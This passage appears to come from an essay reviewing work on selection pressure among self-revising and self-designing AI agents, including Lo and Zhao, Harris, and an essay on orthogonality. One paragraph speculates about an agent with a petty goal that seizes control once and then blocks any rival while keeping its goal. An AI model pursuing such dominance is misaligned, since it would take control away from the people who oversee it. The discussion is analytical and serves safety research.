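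### Who judges the revision?

Self-revision and competition would probably happen together. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion to the model of alignment, compares how quickly a population adapts with and without self-revision. In each generation, every agent bets on one of two conditions, and only those that bet correctly leave copies. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if it divides its bets in proportion to the chance of each condition. In the main example, the chance of one condition rises permanently from 40% to 60%, and only one agent in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already bets in the new proportion.

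With selection alone, the population takes about 145 generations to recover 99% of the growth it loses through poor betting. If agents can also learn and pass on what they have learned, it takes 22. If they also test one altered version of themselves each generation and keep any improvement, it takes 6.2.

These agents judge every change by whether it improves growth, but Lo and Zhao also consider agents that use some other standard. Those agents quickly revise themselves to fit that standard, and testing more alterations only gets them there sooner. Selection can still correct the population, but only through the spread of the rare lineage that bets perfectly.

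Lo and Zhao treat the other standard as a mistake in how somebody has evaluated the agents, but it could also represent something the agents care about. Suppose they revise their bets from 40% to 55% and stop there because they prefer it. By Lo and Zhao's formula, their growth is then about 0.5% per generation below the best possible, compared with about 8% before the revision. The rare lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to catch up with them, instead of about 110 without the revision. An agent that improves everything except a cherished habit may likewise lose so little growth to the habit that it survives for a long time.

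Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, drops the assumption that descendants resemble their parents. In this model, AI systems design their successors, and humans decide how much computing power to give each design's descendants. Fitness need not increase, because a line of systems could keep designing less successful successors.

Harris proves that the population will concentrate on the highest fitness it can reach if two further conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every system must have at least some minimum chance of starting a line of unchanged copies. A playful design would then eventually lose to any fitter design the systems could produce. But humans control fitness in the model, so playful designs could be the fittest if people preferred them. AI systems in the model can't communicate or adjust their designs in response to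 rivals.

### Does selection favour a love of intelligence?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, predicts that competition would favour systems that value intelligence for its own sake. It responds to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The essay argues that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible but unlikely to last. Unlike a rival that valued intelligence itself, the paperclip maker would have to keep translating "paperclip", a rough human category, into the terms of an increasingly sophisticated physics, and to resist changes that made its motives more adaptable.

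The essay supports this with its account of how human goals broadened as intelligence grew. If AI goals broadened in the same way, something like curiosity might flourish because it makes minds more capable. Play and art would be protected only if they did too.

One objection is that the paperclip maker can study physics because physics helps it make paperclips. The essay's answer depends on the burden of translation, but the essay doesn't estimate its size. An agent that loves intelligence may also have a burden, since it might spend a century on beautiful mathematics while the paperclip maker builds factories.

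An agent with a petty goal might also need to win only once, if it could then prevent any rival from arising. The essay replies that keeping control of the future would itself take great and continuing intelligence. That is plausible, but the agent could keep learning how to hold power without changing its goal.

A reader objected that vast numbers of simple agents might outcompete cleverer ones by copying themselves quickly and adopting one another's useful tricks. The reader pointed to ants, which are hugely successful. The reply in the comments was that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This is less reassuring about agents that evolve in minutes, since people also have a good deal of power over the surroundings of bacteria and have not got rid of them.

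The human examples are also weaker evidence than they look. Birth control and monasteries show that people's goals can broaden far beyond reproduction. But contraception lowers fitness, and some vows of celibacy probably do too, so neither is evidence that selection favours broader goals. There is also no sign that people who study abstract mathematics leave more descendants than their neighbours. Older drives, such as the taste for sugar, have survived alongside the new interests.

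The essay lists several findings that would count against its argument. One would be that, in complex environments, agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence. Researchers could test this on a small scale now by having agents trained to explore compete for computing time with agents trained only to produce.
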